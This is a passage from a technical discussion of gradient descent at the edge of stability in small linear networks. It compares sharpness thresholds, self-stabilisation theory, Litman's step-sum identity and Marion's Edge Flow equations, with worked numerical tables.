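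Neither reason is sufficient. A point with negative curvature is not a minimum, so those measurements were taken at weights where training happened to stop. Linear networks can also leave a sharp minimum without moving to a separate valley. During a transient instability, the weights move to a flatter part of the same surface of minima, unless every part of it is too sharp.

A run can become unstable and still converge only if the threshold 2/η lies between the smallest sharpness of any solution and the sharpness that gradient flow leads to. From small balanced weights, gradient flow on a linear network leads to a flattest minimum, so these two values coincide. Gradient descent from such weights therefore either never reaches the threshold or never converges, as Ghosh and colleagues observed.

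The gap is large in Cohen and colleagues' VGG network, which trained successfully with η = 0.16 even though gradient flow took its sharpness to about 178 times the threshold for that step size. Unbalanced or random initial weights create a similar gap in linear networks. This is probably why the 20-layer network could stay at the threshold while its loss fell, and why Marion and Chizat's runs from large Gaussian weights ended at 2/η.

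The theory of self-stabilisation breaks down where the gap closes. Damian, Nichani and Lee assume that the gradient of the sharpness lies in directions where the loss is flat, so that oscillation across a valley pushes the weights along it. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this does not hold exactly in linear networks. For ½(1 − xy)², the size of the failure is easy to calculate:

| Minimum | Slope of the sharpness along the valley | Slope across it |
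|---|---|---|
| (3, ⅓) | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4.2 |

At the sharp minimum, most of the slope points along the valley, and the assumption is a fair approximation. At the flattest minimum, the whole slope points across the valley. Oscillation there shifts the centre of the motion slightly, but the centre can't drift towards a flatter minimum because none exists.

### Two general theories on small linear networks

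Litman argues that gradient descent is forced towards 2/η whenever its steps add up to a long enough path. Let r_k be the average curvature along step k, and d_k the step itself. Adding up the exact formula for the change in loss gives

weighted average of r_k = 2/η − 2(f_start − f_end)/E

where E is the sum of all ‖d_k‖² and each step has weight ‖d_k‖². If E grows without limit and the loss stays bounded, the average must approach 2/η.

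In a permanent oscillation, E grows without limit, so the result applies in full. In a run with very small steps, E is about η times the total fall in the loss, so the right-hand side is close to zero and the formula doesn't force the curvature to be near the threshold. The run from (3, 0.34) with η = 0.3 is an example of transient instability. Its loss starts at 0.0002 and its squared steps add up to about 7.6, so the weighted average curvature is within 0.0001 of the threshold, 6.67. Yet the run ends at a minimum with sharpness 3.2, less than half the threshold. The identity therefore cannot explain why the sharpness *remains* near 2/η in other networks.

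Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, describes the edge of stability with three differential equations. They follow the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size a. The centre moves against the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, and the size obeys

da/dt = (S − 2/η)a

where S is the sharpness at the centre. The equations reproduce the self-stabilisation loop, in which oscillation lowers the sharpness and progressive sharpening brings it back up.

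The first half of this loop carries over to linear networks, but the second half depends on the step size. If the step size is below the flattest-minimum limit, the centre can come to rest at a minimum where S is below the threshold. There is nothing left to learn there, so the sharpness does not rise again and the run settles. If the step size is above the limit, the oscillation keeps the centre away from the minimum, and the pull back towards the minimum raises the sharpness in place of progressive sharpening.

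For two equal weights and η > 1, Marion's equations have a resting state in which S is exactly 2/η and each weight swings by √(2 − 2/η)/3 to either side. At η = 1.1 this swing is 0.142, compared with 0.151 for the true period-two orbit. The agreement gets worse at larger steps because a model with one slowly changing amplitude cannot represent period doubling. On the balanced line, the resting state remains stable as η increases, but the true orbit breaks up into longer cycles at η = 1.236. Marion aims for the simplest system that tracks gradient descent locally, and notes that the derivation would fail for quadratic losses, which rules out linear networks of depth one.

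### Slow decay or permanent oscillation

In a finite simulation with a step size near the flattest-minimum limit, an oscillation that decays slowly looks much like a permanent one. The table gives the approximate swing of each weight around its centre for the two-weight network started from (0.9, 0.9), with step sizes just below and just above the limit. The values come from the expansion near the minimum.

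| Steps | η = 0.999 | η = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

In a plot of the first 200 steps, the oscillation would appear to be still shrinking in both runs, so telling them apart requires a longer run. Unequal weights make this harder, because the oscillation cannot die out until the sharpness has gradually fallen to 2/η.

The starting weights can also hide an instability. Many of the matrix experiments by Ghosh and colleagues start from multiples of the identity, which keep the modes separate except for rounding errors. In the earlier example with singular values 1 and 0.9, rounding errors took about 1,400 steps to matter. Adding a random perturbation of size 10⁻³ at the start would reduce this to about 280.

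For whitened data, comparing η with the flattest-minimum limit answers part of the question without simulation. When η is above the limit, gradient descent that oscillates around the minima is almost never slowly converging to one of them. Even when η is below the limit, a long oscillation in a deeper network could in principle be a cycle that never reaches a stable minimum.
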